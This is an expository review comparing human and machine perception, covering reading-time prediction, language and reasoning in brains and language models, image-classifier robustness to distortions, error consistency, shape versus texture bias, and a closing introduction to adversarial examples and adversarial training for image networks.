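Cotterell thinks researchers avoided this problem for two decades by assuming that the right model is the one that best matches real text. That assumption implies that models that match text better should also predict reading times better, but Oh and Schuler's results count against it. Cotterell wants researchers to choose models based on other evidence about readers, such as the limits of their memory. Some researchers have partly done this by making a model lose earlier words at a rate based on theories of human memory.

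A defender could reply that every theory needs extra assumptions, just as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration predicts little until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell accepts the comparison but points out that physicists fix their force laws in advance and then test them on new cases. In 2026, by contrast, Yoshida and colleagues trained language models on reading times for misleading sentences, and the models then reproduced the slowdowns that ordinary models underestimate. Even these models failed to reproduce some memory effects, so the theory is less flexible in practice than the proof implies.

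This matters for the January claim because a poor fit has two possible causes. The model's expectations may differ from a reader's, or reading time may depend on something other than expectation. The first is likely for rare words, since models are trained on far more text than any person reads. Asking people to guess the next word would test more directly whether expectations differ. Reading times alone are therefore moderate evidence that large models are cognitively implausible, and they apply only to word prediction.

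### Whether language and reasoning are separate

Fedorenko and her colleagues have argued for years that the brain handles language and reasoning in different places. Fedorenko and Varley (2016), in *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing*, review two kinds of evidence:

- Brain scans: researchers find each person's language areas by comparing the activity while reading sentences with the activity while reading lists of made-up words. They then give the same person other tasks. The language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic puzzles, which activate other areas.
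- Brain damage: some people with severe aphasia can barely understand or produce a sentence, yet they can still do arithmetic, work out causes and effects or play chess.

The second kind is more persuasive because it shows that adults can reason without a working language system. But these patients had language until their injury or stroke, so they may have needed it to learn to reason.

A standard language model has no such separation built in and uses the same layers for grammar and arithmetic. Fellous and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI should have separate modules for the two. Some separation could still develop during training. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for it in 18 language models. They used the same method as the brain scans, comparing each unit's response to sentences with its response to made-up words. Switching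 off the units that responded most to sentences badly damaged performance on language tests, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. They also found units specialised for reasoning in some models but not in others.

Language models can have specialised parts, but this doesn't show that their reasoning could survive the loss of language, as it can in people with aphasia. A full test would switch off a model's language units and check whether it could still reason. This is hard to do because a person with aphasia can point to an answer or move a chess piece, while a language model normally has to answer in words. Models that reason by writing out long intermediate steps also depend on language to reason, which people with aphasia evidently don't.

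### When it matters that the method is different

For a tool, these differences from people don't matter if it reaches answers as good as a person's by other means, and predicting rare words better than people do is even an advantage. The researchers Oh, Zhu and Schuler state that their work concerns models of human reading and has no bearing on practical applications.

But if a model does a task by different means than people do, its success doesn't explain how people do it. The model is also a risky substitute for human volunteers in an experiment, because the experiment may depend on human limits that the model lacks. A school that used a large model's surprisal to choose reading material would probably underestimate how hard pupils find a passage full of unfamiliar names.

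Generalising from a test score also becomes harder when a system works differently from people. When a pupil solves a problem, her teacher can reasonably expect her to solve it again with different names, because the teacher knows roughly how people do such problems. With the system, someone has to test whether it can still solve the problem after the names change.

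## Measure people and models on the same distorted images

Photographs suit this test because a researcher can blur or darken a picture step by step without changing what it shows. The best-known collection of distorted photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet's test pictures, each at five strengths. Like most such collections, it did not include a measure of how well people recognize the same pictures.

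### What a fair test requires

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), designed a comparison that later studies still build on:

1. People and models classify the same distorted images.
2. Both choose from the same 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and car.
3. People see each picture for 200 milliseconds, and a noise pattern then replaces it for another 200.
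4. The distortion grows in steps from nothing to very strong, which shows how far people can still do the task.

The choice of images can by itself create a gap between people and models. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped pictures until most people no longer recognised the object. The last small cut lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and computer models' accuracy by only 14, and the researchers concluded that people use features the models lack. But they had chosen the cuts to find the point where people fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when cuts were chosen to find where a neural network fails, the network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one.

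The comparison needs shared categories because ImageNet's labels include over a hundred dog breeds, while most people just say "dog". The researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the labels in each everyday category. If it gave 0.20 to Labrador, 0.15 to beagle and 0.30 to one kind of truck, its answer was "dog", with a total of 0.35. Later studies average the probabilities instead, so a category with many labels has no advantage.

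Standard image networks have no feedback loops, but a person who keeps looking at an image can use feedback from higher brain areas. The short viewing time makes up for this difference, and the noise pattern cuts off most of the feedback. This is fair for studying the first pass of vision, but it puts people at a disadvantage in a test of whether people or models recognize distorted images better in practice, since a driver in fog can look for longer than a fifth of a second.

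The last requirement keeps impossible pictures out of the comparison. A follow-up study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), left out every condition in which people averaged below 20% accuracy; guessing among the 16 categories gives 6.25%. This rule removes conditions that are too hard for people but keeps those that are too hard only for models, so any bias it introduces into the accuracy comparison favours people.

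### The results in 2018

The 2018 study collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory, with five or six people in most of its 12 experiments. It compared them with three convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks were about equally accurate on greyscale pictures and pictures with false colours. People were slightly more accurate on low-contrast pictures and far more accurate on pictures with random noise, blur or rotation. When the noise was strong, one network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

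Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted images to test whether a lack of such training explained the earlier networks' poor performance. The table shows accuracy for two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise makes every pixel a random amount lighter or darker, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clean pictures | Network trained on uniform noise | Network trained on salt-and-pepper noise |
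|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, in colour | 88.5% | 96.7% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% | 10.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not measured | 6.1% | 6.2% | 79.4% |

Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but this advantage did not extend to other distortions. A network trained on uniform noise did no better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise and could barely recognise clean photographs. Training on a mix of distortions hardly helped with new ones. A network trained on eight kinds of image, including salt-and-pepper noise, did well on all eight but scored only 11% on uniform noise.

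People had never practised on most of these artificial distortions either, so some visual systems can be broadly robust without such practice. Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions alone would not solve the problem. The January claim about fragility is right for the networks of 2018.

### How the accuracy gap closed

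The 2021 study compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers, on 17 sets of distorted or simplified pictures. The more robust models beat people on 12 of the sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures whose shape and texture indicate different objects.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, averaged 55.9% across the 17 sets after training on about a million pictures and 67.7% after training on 940 million. The best model, Noisy Student, reached 82.9% with 300 million. Geirhos and colleagues reported mixed feelings about this, because neuroscience had suggested many changes to network design and none was needed.

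The improvement may instead come from training on similar distortions, since pictures from the web are often blurred, grainy or heavily compressed, and some models train on hundreds of millions of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures much like those of ImageNet-C in LAION, a huge collection of web images that many models train on. They therefore invented six distortions that should hardly ever occur online. Models did much worse on the new pictures, which were also further from the web images on a statistical measure of distance, at about 70 compared with 40 for ImageNet-C.

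Nineteen students classified the new pictures in a laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to view each one, so the objection about very short viewing times does not apply. The table gives accuracy averaged over five distortion strengths. EVA-02 is the highly accurate 2023 network from the comparison with monkey brains.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
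| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Covered with bits of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |

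EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions. The best person beat it on the mosaic and matched it on the shifted strips. People beat every model on the vertical lines at full strength. Among general-purpose assistants from 2024, GPT-4o scored below the average person on two of the distortions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on three. Newer assistants may do better.

Li and colleagues think that some of the models' advantage comes from the background. At the highest strength, the geometric shapes and pieces of other photographs hide more than 90% of the object, but a model may still correctly answer "boat" because of a strip of water at the edge of the picture. The same model might misidentify a boat on a trailer.

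In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) moved every pixel of a picture to a random place, which leaves something that looks like coloured static. ResNet-50 still chose the correct object from ten categories 47% of the time, and the mix of colours is almost the only thing it could have used. It had trained on thousands of pictures scrambled in this way, while the human volunteers had 11 practice pictures, so comparing their accuracy mostly measures the difference in practice.

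The claim that people withstand distortions that models cannot is out of date for photographs with ordinary noise, blur or poor lighting. It was already doubtful in 2021, and the 2025 result is stronger evidence against it because the distortions were new to the models.

### Where people still lead

People still do much better than models at putting an object together from scattered cues. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) tests this with 12 families of pictures. On the same 60 items, people averaged 67% and none of three vision-language models exceeded 30%. In the wider test, the gap varied greatly between families. People led by 89% to 18% on one, but the best model led by 88% to 71% on another. Only seven people took part, so the figures for single families are rough.

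These pictures are difficult from the start and have no easy version for comparison, so the result shows that the models lack an ability, not that they lose one under perturbation. The same is true of *DistortBench* (2026), in which people were much better than models at recognising that software had smoothed the noise out of a picture.

### Whether people and models make the same errors

Two students who both score 80% on a test may have missed the same questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart for people and networks. It adapts Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters:

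```
expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 - p1) × (1 - p2)

error consistency  = (observed agreement - expected agreement)
                     / (1 - expected agreement)
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two observers' accuracies, and the observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, they are both wrong on 12, whereas independent observers would both be wrong on about 4. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

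Error consistency cannot reach 1 if the two observers' accuracies differ. An observer who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 50% of the time must disagree on at least 45% of pictures, which limits their error consistency to 0.1. A model that greatly outperforms people will therefore get a low score regardless of how it works. This makes error consistency less informative on the newer tests, where the best models are sometimes far more accurate than people.

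In 2020, models' accuracy was closer to people's, but their errors still differed greatly. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, agreement in errors averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, predicted brain activity well, but its errors agreed no better with people's, averaging 0.066. The two networks' agreement with each other was 0.711.

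Networks probably resemble one another so closely because they trained on the same pictures. In the 2021 study, ResNet-50 and a network of a different design, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68 on edge drawings. Two copies of ResNet-50 scored only 0.10 when one had trained on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks.

Training on more data has improved models' accuracy more than the similarity of their errors to people's. Going from about a million training pictures to 940 million raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points, but its error consistency with people rose only from 0.208 to 0.211. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored 0.169 on error consistency. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, had the highest score at 0.281. On the five image sets where people outperformed the models, the more accurate models made more human-like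 errors, but the other 12 sets showed no such trend. The trend on the five sets is partly to be expected, because a model that is less accurate than people has to catch up by recognising pictures that people recognise.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated these results with margins of error, which were too wide to distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. The paper still found that people agree with each other more than models agree with people.

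Li and colleagues report error consistencies of roughly 0.15 to 0.45 on their new distortions and conclude that better models have not become more human-like. However, only one person saw each picture, so the study has no figure for agreement between people, which we would need to judge whether 0.45 is low.

Error consistency also doesn't measure which wrong answer was given. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) uses the 2018 data to compare how often observers mistake one category for another with how often they make the reverse mistake. If a network labels 20% of bird images as bottles but only 6% of bottle images as birds, the asymmetry is 14 percentage points.

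In 71% of category pairs, people mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse, by about 4 points on average. Networks did this in fewer pairs (54%), but the gap averaged about 14 points because they tended to put everything they could not recognise into the same few categories. Some training on distorted pictures reduced the gap to the human level or below, but the networks' confusions were still concentrated in fewer pairs. Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, including vision transformers, and found that their confusions were more lopsided than people's.

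### Comparing errors at equal difficulty

A model may resemble people on slightly blurred pictures but not on very blurred ones, and an average over all strengths would hide this. It is also hard to match the strengths of different distortions, such as finding how much blur is equivalent to 10% contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes these strengths comparable by measuring every distortion by its effect on people. It compares 31 models, using human answers from the 2021 study for 65 conditions, each one distortion at one strength.

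Their difficulty score has two steps:

```
logit(accuracy) = ln( accuracy / (1 - accuracy) )

difficulty = (average logit when distorted - average logit when clean)
             / spread of the logits when clean
```

The logit stretches the top of the scale, where scores on clean pictures bunch together. The spread is the standard deviation of those scores. If people are right on 95% of clean pictures and 80% of distorted ones, and the spread is 0.5, the logits are 2.94 and 1.39, and the difficulty is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. A more negative value means a harder condition.

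In the real data, the average logit on clean pictures was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), and the spread was 0.28. On that scale, a distortion that cuts people's accuracy to 50% scores about −7.6, and one that reduces it to chance scores about −17.

Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to the 65 scores and the scores for clean pictures. Four curves fitted best, so they divided the scores into four groups. They then ranked the models by how closely the models' errors resembled people's in the two middle groups.

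| Difficulty | How people do | Whose errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on clean pictures | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Much worse, but better than guessing | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Left out |

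Sorting the conditions by difficulty worked well because people's patterns of error depended much more on how hard a condition was than on the type of distortion, such as blur or noise. In the extreme group, people hardly agreed with each other, so models had no common human pattern to match.

The ranking combines error consistency with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong, again after subtracting chance. Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the value for pairs of people under the same condition. If a model scores 0.2 with people and people score 0.4 with each other, the model's ratio is 0.5.

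Overall, no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Several came close on misclassification agreement alone when the distortion was mild. A slightly degraded picture sometimes suggests one particular wrong answer, which seems to mislead both people and models.

Easy pictures are a poor basis for judging how similar models are to people, because the models' ranking changes between mild and strong distortion. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion, but under strong blur or noise their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision transformers showed the reverse pattern, and were less like people under mild distortion even though they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clean pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave an object's shape and texture intact, so observers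 relying on different cues still reach the same answers.

The study can't establish whether the designs themselves cause these differences. All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on ImageNet alone, while CLIP models are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more. The captions, the amount of data or both might explain the vision-language models' position. Each condition also had only four human participants.

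Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is easier to trust because people can predict when it will fail. That helps when the model drives a car among human drivers, but a model that checks a person's work should make different errors from that person so that it can catch their mistakes. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, both misidentify 12 pictures in 100 when their error consistency is 0.5, but only 4 when it is zero.

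## Find out whether a model recognises objects by shape or by texture

Models and people misidentify different pictures, perhaps partly because they rely on different cues. A photograph of a cat shows both the animal's outline and the texture of its fur, and either could be enough to identify it. Ordinary photographs can't be used to tell which cue a model relies on, because both nearly always indicate the same object.

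### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the cues disagree. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 everyday categories. For the elephant-skinned cat, "cat" counts as a shape choice and "elephant" as a texture choice. The score ignores all other answers:

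```
shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)
```

An observer who gives 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 20 others has a shape bias of 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

Ten adults, whose instructions favoured neither cue, scored 0.96. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored between 0.17 and 0.43, with ResNet-50 at 0.22. The researchers used only source pictures that all four networks had named correctly, so the networks could recognise both the ordinary cat and the patch of elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.2 to 0.4 as the typical range for neural networks.

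Networks may learn texture because it is often enough to classify ImageNet's pictures. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, yet its five best guesses included the right category for 70% of the pictures, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network scored only 10% on these pictures even after training on them, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 0.81. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training data.

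### Newer models

Large vision-language models rely more on shape than the early networks did, but none that Lu and colleagues tested relied on it as much as people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking a model to identify the shape or the texture shifts its choices but doesn't fundamentally change which cue it relies on.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, ran a related test on more recent models, using images that combine the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. The result can look like a blurred dog with the thin lines of a clock drawn over it. Coarse structure carries much of an object's overall shape, and fine detail includes most of its texture but also its sharp edges. The table shows how often people and four openly available models named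 the coarse object rather than the fine one.

| Observer | Neutral question | Asked for the coarse object |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | not measured |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1% | 57.1% |

No model in the table chose the coarse object as often as people did, even when the model was asked for it and people were not. People favour coarse structure more when a picture looks small, so the human figure might be lower on a larger screen. The models are also fairly small, and leading ones may behave differently.

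### What the score leaves out

A model can have a high shape bias and recognise almost nothing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. It has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. In practice, when ImageNet networks could answer with any of their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of these images on average and the texture in 21%. Shape bias can also rise while a network gets worse. Storing the weights of ResNet models less and less precisely raised their shape bias on this test but lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

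The images themselves may push networks towards texture, because the texture covers the whole picture, including the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as a white background was gradually changed back to the original.

The experiment may have pushed people the other way, towards shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. The textures were also hard to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is complete agreement. People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they couldn't recognise the textures.

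*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) raises another objection, that the cue that wins a conflict may not be the one that recognition normally depends on. Burgert and colleagues measured dependence by suppressing one cue at a time. They smoothed away surface detail to weaken texture, and cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape. Nine large tiles break up the overall shape, while 36 small ones also break up parts such as ears and wheels.

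ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape, but only 28% when the small tiles broke up the objects' parts. With the small tiles, twenty volunteers kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained by more recent methods kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on the shapes of parts and have no built-in bias towards texture. Their evidence on texture is weaker than their title suggests, because they found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the fine detail. Still, their results and the cue-conflict results both suggest that older networks rely on small areas of a picture and make little use of how those areas fit together.

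### Shapes hidden in scenes

A test of overall shape should therefore make the small areas useless as clues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) does this with IllusionBench, over 32,000 computer-generated scenes whose elements form a larger shape. For instance, the houses of a medieval village might trace the outline of a bird. The hidden shapes are everyday objects, company logos and icons.

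Sixty volunteers identified about 96% of the shapes. Most of the 14 vision-language models identified between 10% and 30%, and nearly all were better at naming the scene. The models could recognise the same shapes when they were shown as plain black-and-white pictures, so the scenes caused the difficulty.

Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because the volunteers had seen worked examples and the models had not. But adding examples to the prompt barely helped the models that could use them, so the missing examples are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Further training can teach a model to recognise hidden shapes. After training on five kinds of scene, CLIP recognised up to 73% of the hidden shapes in six new kinds.

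Lu and colleagues repeated the everyday-objects test with later models. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 21% of the shapes, GPT-4o 15% and Llama 4 Scout 12%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these figures don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

The same experiment showed that a network can do well on cue conflict without recognising overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures has one of the highest cue-conflict scores, but it identified only 14% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for the ordinary version. Its internal activity also grouped the pictures by scene rather than by shape. Training on restyled pictures probably teaches a network to ignore surface patterns, which is enough to pass a test that also uses restyled pictures. The network could still be recognising parts, such as an ear or a wheel, without combining them into a whole.

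Finding hidden shapes is an unusual task, so a model that fails at it may still use shape to recognise an ordinary cat. A claim that a model recognises objects by shape needs support from more than one kind of test.

### Three-dimensional shape

An object's outline changes as it turns, so matching two views of an unfamiliar object requires some grasp of its 3D shape. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested this in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* with sets of three pictures. Two pictures showed the same object from different angles, the third showed another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs and tables, while others were abstract shapes with no name.

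The researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. With three pictures, guessing is right 33% of the time, so a raw accuracy of 86% becomes (86 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 79%.

| Observer | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (more than 300) | 78.9% |
| VGGT, trained on several views of each scene | 83.0% |
| DINOv2, trained on unrelated single pictures | 28.5% |

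The difference between VGGT and people on the odd-one-out task is small enough to be due to chance. VGGT is a transformer that learns to predict how far away each point in a scene is and where the camera was for each view. It was not trained on the odd-one-out task. The researchers gave it the pictures in pairs and recorded the confidence of its distance estimates. Two views of the same object should fit together and produce high confidence, so the researchers took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as VGGT's answer.

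VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so VGGT's extra training on multiple views probably accounts for most of its improvement over DINOv2. Some of the gap could come from the scoring, because the researchers judged DINOv2 by how similar its responses to the pictures were, not by confidence.

VGGT also had difficulty with the same trials as people. People were right 63% of the time on the trials where the model was least confident, and 92.5% of the time where it was most confident. Trials that needed more of the model's layers tended to take people longer. The correlation with reaction time was 0.80 when the researchers averaged over groups of trials, but only 0.16 after they allowed for confidence. They acknowledge that people and the model may have difficulty with the same problems without solving them in the same way.

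In their conference summary, Bonnen and colleagues describe the training signals as self-motion cues like those people get by moving around. They are more cautious in the full paper. VGGT learned camera positions on a fixed map of the scene, not from its own movement, and its information about depth differed from what two eyes provide. Only one of the four multi-view models they tested reached human accuracy, so training on several views isn't enough by itself. But the result shows that a neural network can match people at judging three-dimensional shape, even for objects it has no name for.

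### Whether reliance on shape brings robustness

Reliance on texture would be a neat explanation for fragility. Noise and blur damage fine surface detail long before they hide an outline. Suppose that texture and outline each give a network 1 unit of evidence for "cat" in a clear picture. Heavy noise reduces the evidence from texture to 0.2 and from the outline to 0.9. The total then depends on how much the network counts each cue:

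```
80% texture, 20% outline:   0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34
20% texture, 80% outline:   0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76
```

Both networks have a total of 1 for the clear picture, but the one that counts texture more loses much more of its evidence.

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on restyled pictures mostly fits this explanation. It did better than the ordinary version on almost every distortion they tried, although it hadn't been trained on any of them. The exception was blur, where it did worse, which is a problem for the explanation because blur removes texture and should favour a network that relies on shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges.

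Restyling also exposes a network to more varied pictures, and this variety, rather than shape bias, might be what makes it more robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separates the two by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings that a computer extracts from photographs. This raised the networks' shape bias but did not consistently make them more robust to corruptions, so a higher shape bias alone is not enough.

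A model doesn't need a humanlike shape bias to recognise distorted images as well as people do. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) found that models trained on very large collections of pictures can match people on these images with a clearly lower shape bias. Shape could still matter for a learner that has seen far fewer pictures, such as a child.

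### Shape and robustness in children

Toddlers can already recognise objects from their outlines. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes the experiment behind the ModelVsBaby benchmark, in which a child hears the name of one of eight familiar kinds of object and picks the matching picture from a few. The children did about as well with silhouettes as with photographs, but worse with blurred pictures, objects built from simple blocks, and scattered patches of an object. Larger models generally did better on the same pictures, though their scores depended strongly on how the pictures had been changed.

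Huber and colleagues tested older children, 146 of them aged 4 to 15, along with nine adults. Each person took part in one of three experiments:

- 48 children and three adults named pictures with salt-and-pepper noise.
- 46 children and three adults named pictures with a distortion that scrambles contours.
- 52 children and three adults took the cue-conflict test.

Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds. To keep the youngest participants interested, the researchers turned the task into a game and explained that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the noisy pictures.

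Children aged four to six had a shape bias of 0.88, and the older groups scored up to 0.97. The youngest made more mistakes, partly because they didn't yet know some of the categories well. They recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. But noise lowered their scores, relative to their scores on clear pictures, about as much as it lowered adults' scores. They also outperformed networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection.

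Huber and colleagues then estimated how much each group had seen by counting every fixation as a new picture. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes, and a child has made about 780 million of them by age 13 to 15. The only model with similar robustness for its amount of training had processed 7.2 billion pictures, counting repeats, about nine times as many. The true difference is probably larger, because successive fixations often fall on much the same thing.

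The comparison favours people in some ways. The researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The children answered by pointing at icons, so Burgert and colleagues' objection to icons applies here too. Neither problem explains why children and adults tended to fail on the same noisy pictures. Error consistency averaged 0.36 across age groups, compared with 0.13 between models and people.

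By about age five, children thus have both a strong shape bias and nearly adult robustness. Relying on shape may help them become this robust with so little experience, but they also differ from networks in many other ways, such as having a body and seeing objects move. A more direct test of the role of shape bias is to increase it in a network by imitating infant vision, while keeping the rest of the network unchanged.

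## Test images with changes computed to mislead

Nobody designs fog or camera noise to defeat a particular observer, and the best image models now cope with both about as well as people do. Image models do far worse when someone works out which change will hurt them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to pictures altered in this way. They looked for the smallest change, r, that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing:

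```
find the smallest r such that   network(picture + r) = chosen wrong label
                          and   every pixel of (picture + r) stays between 0 and 1
```

No method finds the smallest misleading change exactly for a neural network, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a numerical search that balances the size of the change against the network's error. The search succeeded on every picture and network tested. AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals.

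Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%. Changes computed to mislead the model reduced accuracy to zero at about one-sixteenth of that strength.

### How tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

```
altered picture = picture + ε × sign( gradient of the loss for each pixel )
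```

Training uses the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss, to adjust the weights and lower the loss. The same calculation can produce a misleading image if the weights stay fixed and the pixels are adjusted to raise the loss. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. Backpropagation finds the directions for all the pixels in one backward pass. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, this method made one well-known network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

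A single unit that just adds up its weighted inputs shows why this works. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 1/255, one brightness level out of 255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects push the same way. If the signs are random, about half push up and half push down, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

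```
matching signs:    150,528  × 0.01 × 1/255  =  5.9
random signs:     √150,528  × 0.01 × 1/255  =  0.015   (typical size)
```

The computed change, with matching signs, is 388 times as effective as the change with random signs, though both alter every input by the same amount. If the output is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, an initial output of −2 means a probability of 12%. The random change leaves the probability at about 12%, while the computed change raises the output to 3.9 and the probability to 98%. The two-pixel edge detector had the same weakness, but the effect was small because only two inputs contributed to it.

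Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks are vulnerable because their units behave almost linearly, which also makes them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. The path from an original picture to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. A real network therefore doesn't behave like one big linear unit even over so short a distance, though the sum above still explains how changes too small to notice can have a large combined effect.

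### Attacks in several steps, and training against them

Because the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better by taking small steps and recalculating it each time. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the rule:

```
next picture = clip( current picture + α × sign( gradient at the current picture ) )
```

The step size is α, and "clip" moves any pixel that has changed by more than the limit back to the limit. Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 100 out of 255, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient points upwards five times in a row, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. If the gradient reverses after the third step, the fourth step lowers the pixel from 106 to 104, a correction the one-step rule cannot make.

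The main defence, adversarial training, runs such an attack at every training step. The computer alters the training pictures to mislead the network in its current state, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered pictures right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

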